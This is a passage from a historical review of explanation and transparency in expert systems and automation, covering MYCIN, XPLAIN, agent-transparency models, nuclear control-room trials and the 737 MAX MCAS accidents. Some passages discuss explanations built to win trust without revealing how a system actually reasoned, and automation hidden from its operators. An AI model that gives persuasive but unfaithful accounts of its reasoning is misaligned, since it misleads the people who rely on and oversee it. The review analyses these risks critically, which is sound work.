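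Swartout had some evidence of what users wanted. In the spring of 1979, he taped medical students and fellows as they used the program and asked their questions aloud. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, which a trace could answer. Others asked why it was doing something, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. A few did not understand what the program was asking them. One, asked whether kidney function was stable, pointed out that the patient's was abnormal but steady. The trials were informal and Swartout did not analyse them statistically, but this last kind of confusion deserves more attention than it got, because a user who misreads a question can get wrong advice even if every later step is correct. XPLAIN did not address this problem.

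The program couldn't answer questions about reasons because the medical knowledge behind its code had stayed in the programmer's head. Swartout therefore had a computer write the code and keep a record of its work. His system, XPLAIN, started from two bodies of knowledge. One held facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacemaking, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. The other held general principles of treatment, such as checking for any finding that makes a drug's dangerous effect worse and reducing the dose if it is present.

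XPLAIN searched the facts for anything that fitted the principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote code for each. It also recorded how it had derived the code from the principle and the facts, so when a user typed "why?" at the question about potassium, the new system could explain that low potassium and digitalis both push the heart towards ventricular fibrillation, and that it would lower the dose if potassium was low. At the next question, about calcium, it gave a shorter answer and pointed out the parallel.

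This kept the explanation tied to the program, because the reasons shown were the ones that had generated the code. But someone had to supply all the facts and principles in a form from which a computer could write the program, so a team could not simply add this to an expert system already in use.

### A separate line of explanation

Other researchers separated the explanation from the system's own reasoning. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue that a trace suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. They distinguish the line of reasoning, the steps by which the system reached its conclusion, from the line of explanation, the steps that best lead a person to it. In their view, a good explanation may have to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information that the system never used. Producing the explanation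 then becomes a distinct problem that a second program can solve.

The idea spread to other fields. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes a tool that justifies plans for machining parts. When a user questions some aspect of a plan, the tool constructs lines of reasoning that might support it, without relying on the planner's trace.

Users benefit because the second program can leave out the bookkeeping, start from the most telling evidence and give the medical or engineering reason that the rules omit. It can also explain conclusions reached by methods that nobody could follow step by step. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field for the US defence research agency DARPA, places this work in a second generation of explanation systems. The builders of these systems had learned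 that summarising a program's inner workings wasn't enough, because the summary could be true but incomprehensible or irrelevant.

Reconstructed explanations may not show how the system actually reached its result. If MYCIN had wrongly inferred that the meningitis patient was not taking steroids and settled on the wrong organism, a reconstructing program would start from that organism and look for the best medical argument from the patient's findings to it. It may well find a plausible one, since several organisms cause similar symptoms. The physician would then read a clear, medically sound case for a wrong diagnosis, and the faulty inference about steroids would not appear. The rule trace was clumsy, but it gave the physician a chance of finding the error.

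The reconstruction might still help if the second program has better knowledge than the first, because its failure to build a convincing argument would warn users that the first program's conclusion may be wrong. But the reconstruction is then a second opinion, and users should know that. Mueller and colleagues warn that a justification may aim to win trust instead of informing people about a system's strengths and limits, such as when a program defends its advice by pointing out that the country's best physicians contributed to it.

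XPLAIN shows that designers have more options than an exact trace or a readable story. They can add reasons to the record while they build the system, which is laborious, or invent them afterwards, which is easier but riskier. For an operator judging whether a particular piece of advice is sound, a sensible arrangement is a reconstructed summary with the trace underneath, provided the display makes clear which is which.

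### The user of a computer consultant

All of this work assumed a consultation format, in which the program asked for data, reached a conclusion and explained itself on request. In *Cognitive Technologies*, the article that describes the user as a filter for bad solutions, Woods objected to this format. He argued that its designers were using a human to connect the machine to the world, because someone had to type in the data and carry out the decision, instead of asking how to connect the machine to a user.

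The user of such a system is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine. In practice, the user can only accept or reject its solution, and either choice can easily be a mistake. Users who want to stay in charge may reject every solution and look for evidence that the machine is unreliable, while those who would be severely blamed for wrongly overruling it may accept every solution. Woods calls this a double bind between responsibility and authority. By contrast, when a physician refers a patient to a human specialist, the specialist usually takes over both responsibility and authority for the case.

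A rule trace gives the user better grounds for accepting or rejecting the system's answer, but leaves those as the only choices. Woods quotes an account of an automatic circuit-design program that lays out a whole circuit except for five wires it cannot place, and expects the engineer to finish the job. The engineer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, and so has to rethink the design from the beginning. An explanation of the layout would help, but it would help more if the engineer could steer the layout while the program was still working on it.

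Users could protect themselves by solving every problem on their own and comparing answers, but this removes much of the aid's benefit. As Woods points out, it also has the user and the aid doing the same job when they could contribute different things. It also assumes that users keep the skill to solve the problems themselves, which Bainbridge had doubted for plant operators.

Designers tended to see reluctant users as the problem. Woods cites a proposal to let physicians enter facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. This would make the consultation feel more thorough but mislead physicians about how the program had reached its advice. He had also met commercial developers who worried about showing rule traces at all, because a competitor who collected enough of them could copy the system.

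Woods looked for a better model in studies of people advising other people. In the early 1980s, Alty and Coombs had examined how university computer users got help from specialists. The unsatisfactory sessions resembled a consultation with an expert system. The adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and gave a solution with little indication of how they had reached it. The solution usually solved a problem, but often one that was only similar to the user's. In the better sessions, the user and adviser shared control, and each ventured into the other's area of expertise to work out what the problem was.

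On this view, a good adviser can answer questions such as what an action would do, what side effects it would have and what must be in place first. Woods wanted computers to give this kind of advice while the person worked on the problem. They could criticise the person's plan or use graphic displays to let the person see the relevant relationships directly.

The tetracycline rule can be used in either a consultant or a critic. A consultant applies it by leaving the drug off its list of recommendations. A critic does nothing until a physician proposes tetracycline for a six-year-old, and then warns about the risk to the child's teeth. By then the physician has a plan, knows why the warning appeared, and can judge whether this child is an exception.

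### Technicians who followed, and technicians who took part

Woods's 1985 argument was about a hypothetical system. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) examined a real expert system that technicians used for troubleshooting. It looked at how active and passive users performed and what happened when the machine left its intended path.

The consultant design requires only a passive user, who carries out the tests the machine specifies and reports the results. But when the machine's questions no longer fit the equipment, someone has to notice, and a person who has only been following instructions is badly placed to do so.

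An active user forms a view of the fault along the way and tries to work out the purpose of each test the machine requests. When the machine's questions start to go wrong, the user can compare them with this understanding.

Process transparency can help an active user well before there is a final answer to approve. A technician who has to guess which conclusion the machine is testing would be better off if the machine displayed it.

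### Programs that watched the user's steps

The criticising program that Woods described already existed in a few forms. In *Critiquing systems for decision support*, Irandoust (2006) explains that an expert system takes a description of the problem and returns a solution, while a critiquing system also takes the user's own complete or partial solution and returns comments on it. A critiquing system can be useful even when its knowledge is incomplete, because it can spot a particular kind of mistake without being able to solve the whole problem.

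The best evidence from this period comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to find out which antibodies the patient has against other people's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of cells whose surface markers are known, to see which ones react. If a cell with a certain marker does not react, the patient probably lacks the antibody for that marker, and the technologist crosses that antibody off. During this long process, crossing off the correct antibody too early, or stopping before checking for a second one, can lead to the wrong diagnosis.

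Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critic program for antibody identification. It monitored the technologist's steps and criticised them, whereas a consultant program would have given its own answer.

Technologists who had the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four test cases than a control group without decision support, but the critic did not fix the errors in one case.

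The result doesn't show whether critics work better than consultants, because the control group had no decision support. The experiment can't separate the benefit of having the program watch the technologist's steps from the benefit of having the knowledge in the computer at all. A conventional expert system with the same rules might also have reduced misdiagnoses. The difference would probably show when the program's knowledge falls short and a consultant recommends something wrong.

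Smith had studied that situation in flight planning with C. Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton. In their experiments, early suggestions from the computer led users towards poor plans.

Woods wondered in 1985 whether a machine that offered its own solution would widen or narrow people's search for alternatives. In these experiments, the suggestions seem to have narrowed it. That can happen if people look at the situation with the suggested plan already in mind and find reasons to think it is good enough.

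MYCIN's developers understood process transparency as giving the conclusion first and the reasons on request. The problem is that by the time a user asks for the reasons, the conclusion may have influenced what they will accept as a good reason. A critic, a program that comments on a step only after the person has committed to it, largely avoids this. But a technologist who has come to rely on its warnings may take the absence of a warning as approval when the program has no basis for judging the step.

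## Models of what an operator should be shown, 2004 to 2020

Research on cockpits, control rooms and expert systems had produced the complaint that people could not see enough of how their machines worked. This was too general to help designers decide what to put on a screen. From 2004 on, researchers drew up more specific lists of what operators should see. Some of these researchers worked for the US military, which wanted one person to be able to supervise several uncrewed vehicles.

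### Performance, process and purpose

Many of these lists go back to Lee and See's 2004 review of research on trust, *Trust in automation*. The review def​ines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help an individual reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a controller and still lack the time to switch it on.

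Lee and See wanted people's trust in a machine to match what it could do. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. But operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that might have helped them.

The review sorts the information that trust can rest on into three kinds:

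- **Performance** is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is now and has been in the past.
- **Process** is how it works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that.

These correspond to three grounds for trusting a person: ability, integrity and benevolence. The parallel is weakest for purpose, because a machine has no goodwill towards its operator, who can only know what the machine's designers intended.

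Trust based on process should hold up better in new situations than trust based on past results. Lee and See come close to arguing this. Suppose a route planner for an uncrewed vehicle has chosen good routes on 95 of its last 100 trips, all in dry weather. That record is of little help when it rains hard. An operator who knows that the planner estimates speed from the type of road, and has no data on mud, can expect it to overestimate speed on dirt tracks. If the planner did measure how wet the ground was, the operator would have some reason to trust it even in its first storm.

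Some experiments in the review fit this argument. People kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, and a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, because operators can work around an error they understand.

The advantage depends on understanding the process correctly, since a wrong idea of how the planner works also carries over to the next situation. A more detailed record of past performance can give some of the same benefit. Lee and See recommend showing how performance varied with the circumstances, but such a record can show how the planner performs in the rain only if someone has already tried it there.

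For process, they recommended simplifying the algorithms and revealing intermediate results in a form operators can follow. Like Bainbridge, they thought a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better. They also warned designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. In one study they reviewed, pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

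### Lyons's models of robot and operator

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) extended the list to robots that act with some independence. Earlier experimenters had each tended to study one kind of information, such as the reason for an unexpected action or the system's reliability. Lyons, who worked at the US Air Force's research office, thought operators would need several kinds and grouped them into "models".

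The intention model covers why people built the robot and how it behaves towards humans in general, including when it might override an order. The task model covers the robot's current goal, its progress and its limits. For example, when a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time, the operator can leave it alone if the display shows that its goal is to check a victim for signs of life. If the goal is to return to base, something has probably gone wrong.

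The analytic model, which covers how the robot turns data into decisions, is closest to process transparency. One of Lyons's examples is a robot that combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to locate emergency zones. An operator who knows this and learns that someone has compromised the ground sensors can take over more of the navigation. Knowing only the robot's purpose and past success would not have alerted the operator to this risk. The environment model covers the robot's information about terrain, weather, threats and time limits. For instance, it might show that the robot has climbed to avoid hostile fire and that its sensors work less well at that height.

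Lyons also wanted robots to show the information they had about the people they work with. A teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A human-state model covers signs that the operator is overloaded, distressed or tired. Showing this information is a form of transparency because the machine may act on it. If a car takes control because it has classed the driver as drowsy, the driver needs to see that classification to be able to dispute it.

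The paper proposes these categories without testing them. Putting all of them on one screen would be a mistake. Lyons warns that too much information may confuse and frustrate users, and suggests teaching some of it in training. The intention and analytic models are good candidates for training because they change less from minute to minute than the robot's task or surroundings.

### Three levels of agent transparency

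The best-known model came from the US Army Research Laboratory a year later. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what an interface should show about an "agent", a system that plans and acts with some independence. It draws on purpose, process and performance, and on the description of software agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions. It takes its overall structure from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: noticing, understanding and foreseeing.

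1. **Level 1** shows what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, progress and proposed actions.
2. **Level 2** shows why: its reasoning, the constraints it has taken into account and the trade-offs between alternatives.
3. **Level 3** shows what the agent predicts: the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

An invented example shows how the levels divide up a decision. At 13:00 an uncrewed vehicle has to deliver medical supplies to a squad that needs them by 14:00. It can take a 12-kilometre valley road or an 18-kilometre ridge track. It averages 24 kilometres an hour on either and burns a litre of fuel per kilometre. The planner chooses the ridge.

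| Level | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: reach the squad by 14:00. Fuel: 30 litres. Proposed route: ridge track, 18 km |
| 2 | Valley road is shorter but crosses a ford. Depth at 10:00: 70 cm. Vehicle's limit: 50 cm. Ridge track leaves 12 litres; required reserve is 10 |
| 3 | Arrival at about 13:45, probably between 13:35 and 14:05. Chance of arriving by 14:00: 80%. Mud on the ridge unknown |

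With level 1 alone, the operator sees the vehicle taking the long way round and doesn't know why. Level 3 adds that the vehicle has a one-in-five chance of arriving late. Only level 2 shows that the choice of route depends on a three-hour-old reading from the ford. If engineers there have just radioed that the water is down to 40 centimetres, the operator can send the vehicle through the valley, and it should arrive at 13:30 with 18 litres left.

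Chen and colleagues suggest that operators may not always need all three levels, and that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. In this example, leaving out the reasons would hide the mistake. Leaving them out makes more sense when the operator has no time to check them or no information to check them against.

The model's stated aim is to help people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Chen and colleagues said they did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since seeing an unreliable agent clearly should lower trust in it. They also noted that an operator may rightly reject a plan but replace it with another bad one, which acceptance rates would not show.

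Much of their report is about how to show all this without making people read paragraphs. In one design, larger icons mark the vehicles that can reach a target sooner, and fainter icons mark those that lack the right equipment, so an operator can see at a glance why the planner passed over the nearest vehicle. A robot that the laboratory was developing to accompany soldiers also displayed what information it lacked. For instance, a blue icon of a cell tower meant that it needed more information about signal strength.

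Uncertainty was harder to display. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but it changes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges and graphics as alternatives to bare numbers. They also recommend describing military plans by their chance of success rather than failure, because people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. That may be good advice, but "80% on time" and "20% late" contain the same information, so if operators accept more plans with the first wording, only their threshold for accepting a plan has changed.

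### What counts as process, and for whom

The three models use some of the same words for different things. For Lee and See, purpose is the reason designers built the system. In Chen and colleagues' three-level model, it is the agent's current goal, such as reaching the squad by 14:00. That model also splits process between two levels, with the agent's planning process and progress at level 1 and the reasoning behind the plan at level 2.

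They also differ on who needs the information. The 2014 model is about the operator at the screen. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, also include designers and testers, and want all three groups to share an understanding of what the system is meant to do. Testers may want the full rule for ruling out fords so they can try it on hundreds of cases, while the operator mainly needs to know that the rule has just ruled out a particular ford.

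| | What counts as process | Who needs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and See | The algorithms and how well they suit the situation | The operator | During work and in training |
| Lyons | Mainly the analytic model; the task model gives the steps | The operator, and in later work designers and testers | Before, during or after use |
| Chen and colleagues | Reasoning and constraints; also planning and progress | The operator | Mainly on the display during work |

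### The case against the three levels

By 2020 the three-level model had dominated human-factors writing on transparency for more than five years. Skraaning and colleagues called it the most ambitious account of seeing-into transparency, but they also thought that its conceptual foundations were weak, its content and structure ambiguous, and its claims too broad. (They credit it to the Air Force's laboratory, though it was the Army's.)

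They make the conceptual criticism only briefly, but support for it is easy to find in the 2014 report, which lists past performance at both level 2 and level 3. The route example is also hard to classify. The 12 litres left at the end of the trip is a prediction, which suggests level 3, but Chen and colleagues discuss such fuel displays under level 2 because fuel constrains the plan. Any planner that chooses by comparing predicted outcomes will blur the distinction between the two levels, because its predictions are also its reasons for choosing.

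The borrowed structure also fits poorly. Endsley's levels have a natural order, because people have to notice something before they can understand it. Chen and colleagues describe their own levels as different aspects of transparency and say an operator might use the first and third without the second, so it is unclear why they should be levels.

Skraaning and colleagues' other main complaint was that designers put the same information at different levels, sometimes within a single interface. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, describes experiments that differ in this way. In one experiment based on the model, the fullest display added statements of uncertainty to the plan and the reasoning, such as doubt about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. In two others, the experimenters added predicted outcomes at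 one step and uncertainty at the next, although the model puts both at level 3. One of these interfaces also had a panel labelled "Projected Plan Success" that showed reasoning, specifically how the agent weighed speed, fuel and other factors. A finding about "level 3" can therefore refer to different information in different experiments.

The 2014 report partly defends the model by stating that the information an operator needs depends on the situation. It also calls for tests in several domains to see whether results carry over. If needs vary in this way, interfaces for different jobs should differ. But that makes it hard to use the levels as a scale for ranking displays by transparency, as experimenters did. The model works reasonably well as a checklist of what a designer should include, but much less well as a measure of transparency.

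### Glass, translucent and black boxes

Skraaning and colleagues proposed a division of their own, by how much of the automation a design lets operators see:

- In a **glass box**, the operator can see the inner workings. They put Lyons's models and the three-level model here, along with AI methods that people can interpret directly.
- In a **translucent box**, the operator gets a useful but limited view.
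- In a **black box**, the operator sees only what goes in and what comes out.

The black boxes include fly-by-wire aircraft controls, in which electronics carry the pilot's commands, and deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. After an accident, an investigator could reconstruct what the aircraft's controls did, but might not be able to do the same for a deep learning system.

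They also distinguish three levels of operator comprehension. With full comprehension, the operator understands how the automation works. With minimal comprehension, the automation runs unnoticed in the background. Attainable comprehension falls between the two, and means that operators can work out a simplified rationale for the decisions of otherwise opaque automation.

These depths don't follow automatically from the boxes. MYCIN was close to a glass box, but a physician reading its rules could still fail to see why it asked about alcoholism before steroids. As the authors point out, seeing into a box also doesn't mean being able to control what is in it.

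The translucent box is the new idea here, and the least developed. The authors had found no existing design method for it and suggested looking at how people work with a butler, a horse or a hunting dog without completely understanding them. A rider, for example, can learn what frightens a horse without knowing much about its brain.

Skraaning and colleagues describe the simplified rationale as a way to "justify and build trust in" the automation's decisions, but a rationale that does only this persuades operators without helping them check the decision. In the route example, "the ridge is safer" builds trust, but "the ford was too deep at 10:00" is just as short and gives the operator something to check. Skraaning and colleagues did see a risk in telling operators only what they need to know, and left open how a regulator could test such a design.

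### Explaining at a quieter time

Every extra item on a display takes time to read, and operators often have automation because they are too busy. They are likely to be busiest when something goes wrong, which is also when they most need to understand what the machine is doing. In some work, such as deep-space missions or military operations under radio jamming, the explanation may not reach the operator.

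A 2018 proposal for "displaced transparency" would move some of the explanation to planning and training beforehand, or to a review afterwards. In its example, a reconnaissance vehicle will spend an hour travelling to an area and an hour searching it. If it finds a target, it will watch the target for an hour, and otherwise it will leave. Forty-five minutes in, a supervisor who helped to plan the mission knows roughly where the vehicle is, why it is travelling and what it will do next, even with no message from it and nothing on the screen. That knowledge covers all three levels of the 2014 model. If the vehicle later reports only that it is watching something, the supervisor can infer that it found a target. The vehicle then needs to explain only departures from the plan, though a supervisor who hears nothing can't be sure there haven't been any.

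A review after the mission cannot prevent mistakes during it, but it can help with the next mission. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average. This evidence is about people reviewing their work, however, and the 2018 proposal did not include an experiment with machines.

Training also has limits, as the gaps in the 737-300 pilots' knowledge of their automation showed, and it can't cover information that doesn't exist until the work begins. Operators can learn in advance that the route planner rules out any ford deeper than 50 centimetres and never checks how old the depth reading is. The display can then leave out the rule, but it still has to show that today's reading, taken at 10:00, was 70 centimetres.

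## Trials with operators, and the 737 MAX accidents, 2009 to 2026

The design models listed what a display should contain, but experiments on whether operators do better with such displays came late. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for controlled tests in safety-critical work that were published between 2000 and January 2021. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. More than half concerned military tasks, and 12 of the 17 used students or other people who did not do the job for a living.

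### Convoys, drones and a robot soldier

In 2016 Mercado and colleagues tested the three-level model on people defending a simulated base with uncrewed land, air and sea vehicles. A software agent proposed plans, and participants had to pick the best one by comparing the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. The simplest display showed the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, and the third also showed its predictions and their uncertainty.

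Van de Merwe and colleagues report that people with the fuller displays accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones, as they should if a display exposes errors. Their workload did not rise, whether measured by questionnaire or by eye tracking. Skraaning and colleagues note that the effect on trust appeared only in certain blocks of trials.

More information did not always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. The experimenters treated accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency.

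In their first experiment, participants had information about events on the current route but not on the suggested one. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons made them less complacent. But when the display also included information that participants found ambiguous, complacency returned, performance fell and trust matched the agent's reliability less well. Bhaskara had noticed in other early experiments too that the highest level of transparency was not always the best.

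In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons made little difference. Differences between individuals seemed to matter more. A likely explanation is that these participants could check the suggestion themselves, whereas people who can see only one route have to rely on the agent's reasons to learn about the other. If so, the value of showing an agent's reasoning depends heavily on what else the operator can see, and a trial that gives operators very little other information will make the reasoning look more useful than it would be in a well-equipped control room.

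In several other experiments, participants had nothing to accept or reject. They looked out for threats while watching a simulated robot accompany a squad of soldiers, and could not intervene. The display could show the robot's supplies, its priorities, how its actions were predicted to affect its supplies, and its uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) found some of the improvements in situation awareness that the three-level model predicts, but Skraaning and colleagues describe them as small. In one experiment with this robot, people understood and predicted events better but had to look at the display for longer. Another, which added the deeper reasons behind the robot's behaviour, found no improvement.

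Guznov and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a simple robot on a track and put it back when it strayed. In one version, the robot's messages reported what it detected and what it was doing, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. In the fuller version, the messages added that the purpose was to avoid a collision. Situation awareness and performance did not change, but people reported more workload, mostly on the scale for physical effort, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since people could guess the purpose from the shorter messages.

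Two drone experiments had better results with a different kind of message, which told operators what part of the job they needed to take over. When a drone had lost some of its abilities, it could send a text asking the operator to control its altitude and speed and saying it could still follow its flight path. With this kind of information, operators reported better situation awareness and lower workload.

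Skraaning and colleagues called the evidence for the three-level model "fickle" and thought it too early to accept the model as validated. Performance rose with each level in some experiments but not in others. The researchers also wanted a control condition without any of the model's levels. Most experiments had compared lower levels of transparency with higher ones, and these comparisons could not show what the simplest display contributed.

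### Three experiments in nuclear control rooms

The most realistic trials used licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the workings of an entire nuclear power plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three of them.

Two of the experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the main types in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous in the current situation. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations and protections keep values within operating and safety limits, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. An operator may see a valve close without knowing which of these closed it.

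The new displays marked automatic activity next to the components involved, on the diagrams crews already used. Dedicated displays also let crews follow controllers and programs in detail, and verbal messages described what the automation was doing.

In the third experiment, at the Halden laboratory in Norway in 2009, an agent took over the whole plant. It carried out the start-up procedure from cold to 50% reactor power and did some basic monitoring. When something went wrong, it paused and held the plant in its current state until the crew fixed the problem and pressed "Continue". Without the new displays, operators had to work out the agent's progress from readings such as temperatures and flows. The displays also showed them the agent's past and current activities, its next actions and any alerts.

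| Measure | Component automation (two experiments) | Start-up agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Reaching the scenario's goals | Better | No difference |
| Self-rated workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in one experiment | No difference |

In the experiment that found improved situation awareness, some crews got no verbal messages, some heard which equipment had failed, and some also heard why. Only messages that included the reasons raised operators' ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that such a scale may measure confidence more than awareness. The faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence.

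Jamieson described the start-up displays in a talk whose slides appear in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a Norwegian conference report. Operators liked the design because they said it gave a good overview and helped them predict what the agent would do, and their trust in the automation rose. But they got worse at noticing deviations in the plant, which a developer who asked only for their opinions would have missed.

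Divided attention may explain why showing the automation's activity helped with valves and controllers but not with the start-up agent. Operators had to follow both the plant and the agent, and the agent's displays were on separate screens that may have drawn their eyes away from the plant. Unlike most other explanations, this one accounts for the drop in detection. But separate screens can't be the whole reason, because the component experiments had some too. Those experiments also showed information on the plant diagrams themselves, so an operator checking a pump would see the automation's activity at the same time.

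Another possible explanation is that the crews had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant. But they were just as new to it without the displays, so their inexperience could more easily explain why the displays didn't help than why detection got worse.

Operators may also have had little need for the displays. Jamieson and Skraaning later searched the recordings for moments when crews had lost track of the plant. They classed 127 of 144 observations as clearly normal, had experts examine the other 17, and concluded that the loss of performance expected under heavy automation had not occurred. If operators could already follow events from the plant's readings, a display of the agent's activities would have given them more to read but little new information.

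The displays were also weakest when the crew had to act. Operators complained that the strategy was unclear when the agent had paused, for instance because of a problem with the steam that seals the turbine. They could see the agent's progress but had few ways to redirect it, and they wanted more control. Christoffersen and Woods had warned about this combination of visible progress and limited control.

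The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, partly because it varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity at the same time. Divided attention looks the most convincing. A fairly direct test would compare showing the agent's activity on the plant diagrams with showing it on the separate screens. Until someone does that, the apparent failure of transparency for "agents" could just as well be due to where the information was displayed.

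### Showing the plant instead of the automation

Halden also hosted a test of ecological displays, which show how the plant's flows and limits relate. For *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) recruited six licensed crews from a plant identical to the simulated one. They compared three sets of displays for the turbine side of the plant: a computer version of the old wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and an ecological set.

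Each crew worked through six scenarios, three with faults that plant procedures covered and three with faults that no procedure could resolve. In each scenario, a disturbance developed for five to ten minutes before an alarm sounded, and the crew then had about half an hour to deal with it. An expert scored the turbine operator's actions against solutions prepared in advance, awarding up to three points for each.

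The ecological displays did not improve scores overall, but they had a marked advantage in the minutes before the first alarm in a scenario with an unforeseen fault. The combination of display, type of fault and phase explained 12% of the variation in scores after adjusting for workload (p = 0.02). After the first alarm, scores were about equal across the three sets of displays.

That fits the argument that ecological displays can reveal unforeseen faults, but not the researchers' other prediction, that operators would also be better at solving such faults once they knew about them. Noticing a leak early is very useful, but the operator still needs to know what to do about it.

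The evidence is limited. Each crew used each set of displays only once with each type of fault, so the crucial comparison has only six observations per display. The expert scored the crews live and presumably knew which displays they had. Some of the researchers had also designed the ecological displays. Still, the trial tested professionals in a realistic simulator with faults they hadn't rehearsed, which very few trials of any display have done.

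### A hidden function on the 737 MAX

The component-level displays had worked by showing crews what the automation was doing to the plant without their knowledge. Boeing's 737 MAX also had an automatic function that could act without the crew's knowledge, but no display showed it to the pilots.

The 737 MAX's larger, more efficient engines did not fit under the wings of the older 737. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. Because training pilots on a new type is expensive, Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like earlier models, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). During manual flight, when a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

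On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty sensor reported that the nose was far too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so it had no contrary reading. It pushed the nose down. The pilots used the trim switches on their control wheels to bring it up again. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again, and since the sensor was still reporting a high angle, it did. The accidents killed 189 and 157 people, 346 in all. (Skraaning and colleagues, whose report analyses the case, print the total as 364.)

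Boeing had deliberately left MCAS out of the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Emails presented to the US Senate show the company asking the regulator to approve the removal, and the minutes of an internal meeting record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Skraaning and colleagues treat MCAS as a seeing-through design. Boeing considered it a fail-safe function that would work in the background and never need a pilot's help.

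Early in development, Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure. The light probably would not have helped much. In both accidents MCAS worked as designed but acted on a false sensor reading, so the light might have stayed dark throughout unless it also responded to bad sensor data.

| Possible display | What the crew could have learned |
|---|---|
| Light for an MCAS failure | Perhaps nothing, since the software was running as designed |
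| Message that MCAS is pushing the nose down | Why the nose keeps dropping, and which function to stop |
| Readings from both angle-of-attack sensors | The sensors disagree, so the reason for pushing the nose down may be false |

Only the last two show process, and they work best together. With just the message, a crew might have concluded that the aircraft really was close to a stall. If they had seen only that the sensors disagreed, they would not have known that anything was responding to the sensors' readings.

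The pilots did have one sign of what was happening, because two large wheels beside the pilots' seats on a 737 turn whenever the stabiliser moves. But another automatic function, the speed trim system, also turns them in ordinary flight, so a moving wheel was not unusual. Much like the slowly turning control wheel in Norman's cases, it was visible to everyone but easy to overlook or misread.

A better display could have given the Ethiopian crew only limited help. Boeing had told pilots about MCAS after the Lion Air crash. The crew switched off the electric power to the trim, which stopped MCAS, but then could not turn the trim wheel by hand to move the stabiliser. The power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A clear message might have led them to switch the trim off sooner, when less correction was needed, but it could not have made the wheel easier to turn.

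A display also would not have removed the underlying fault, which was that a powerful function depended on a single sensor. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that MCAS might have been safe without any display if it had compared several sensors and if those sensors had been maintained more dependably. They conclude that designers should test the decision to hide a function in realistic conditions, with people at the controls, not that hidden automation is wrong in general. That seems right, and such a test would have to include a failed sensor, because there was nothing for the pilots to notice when the data were good.

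### Counting the results

In 2020 Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft reviewed five experiments and found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but more transparency did not reliably improve performance. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, grouping them by the operator's task.

| Operator's role | Studies | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the machine's proposals | 6 | More correct decisions in most studies that measured them; no added workload; mixed effects on speed |
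| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Mostly better performance, except with the nuclear start-up agent and the robot on the track |
| Watching only | 6 | No clear pattern |

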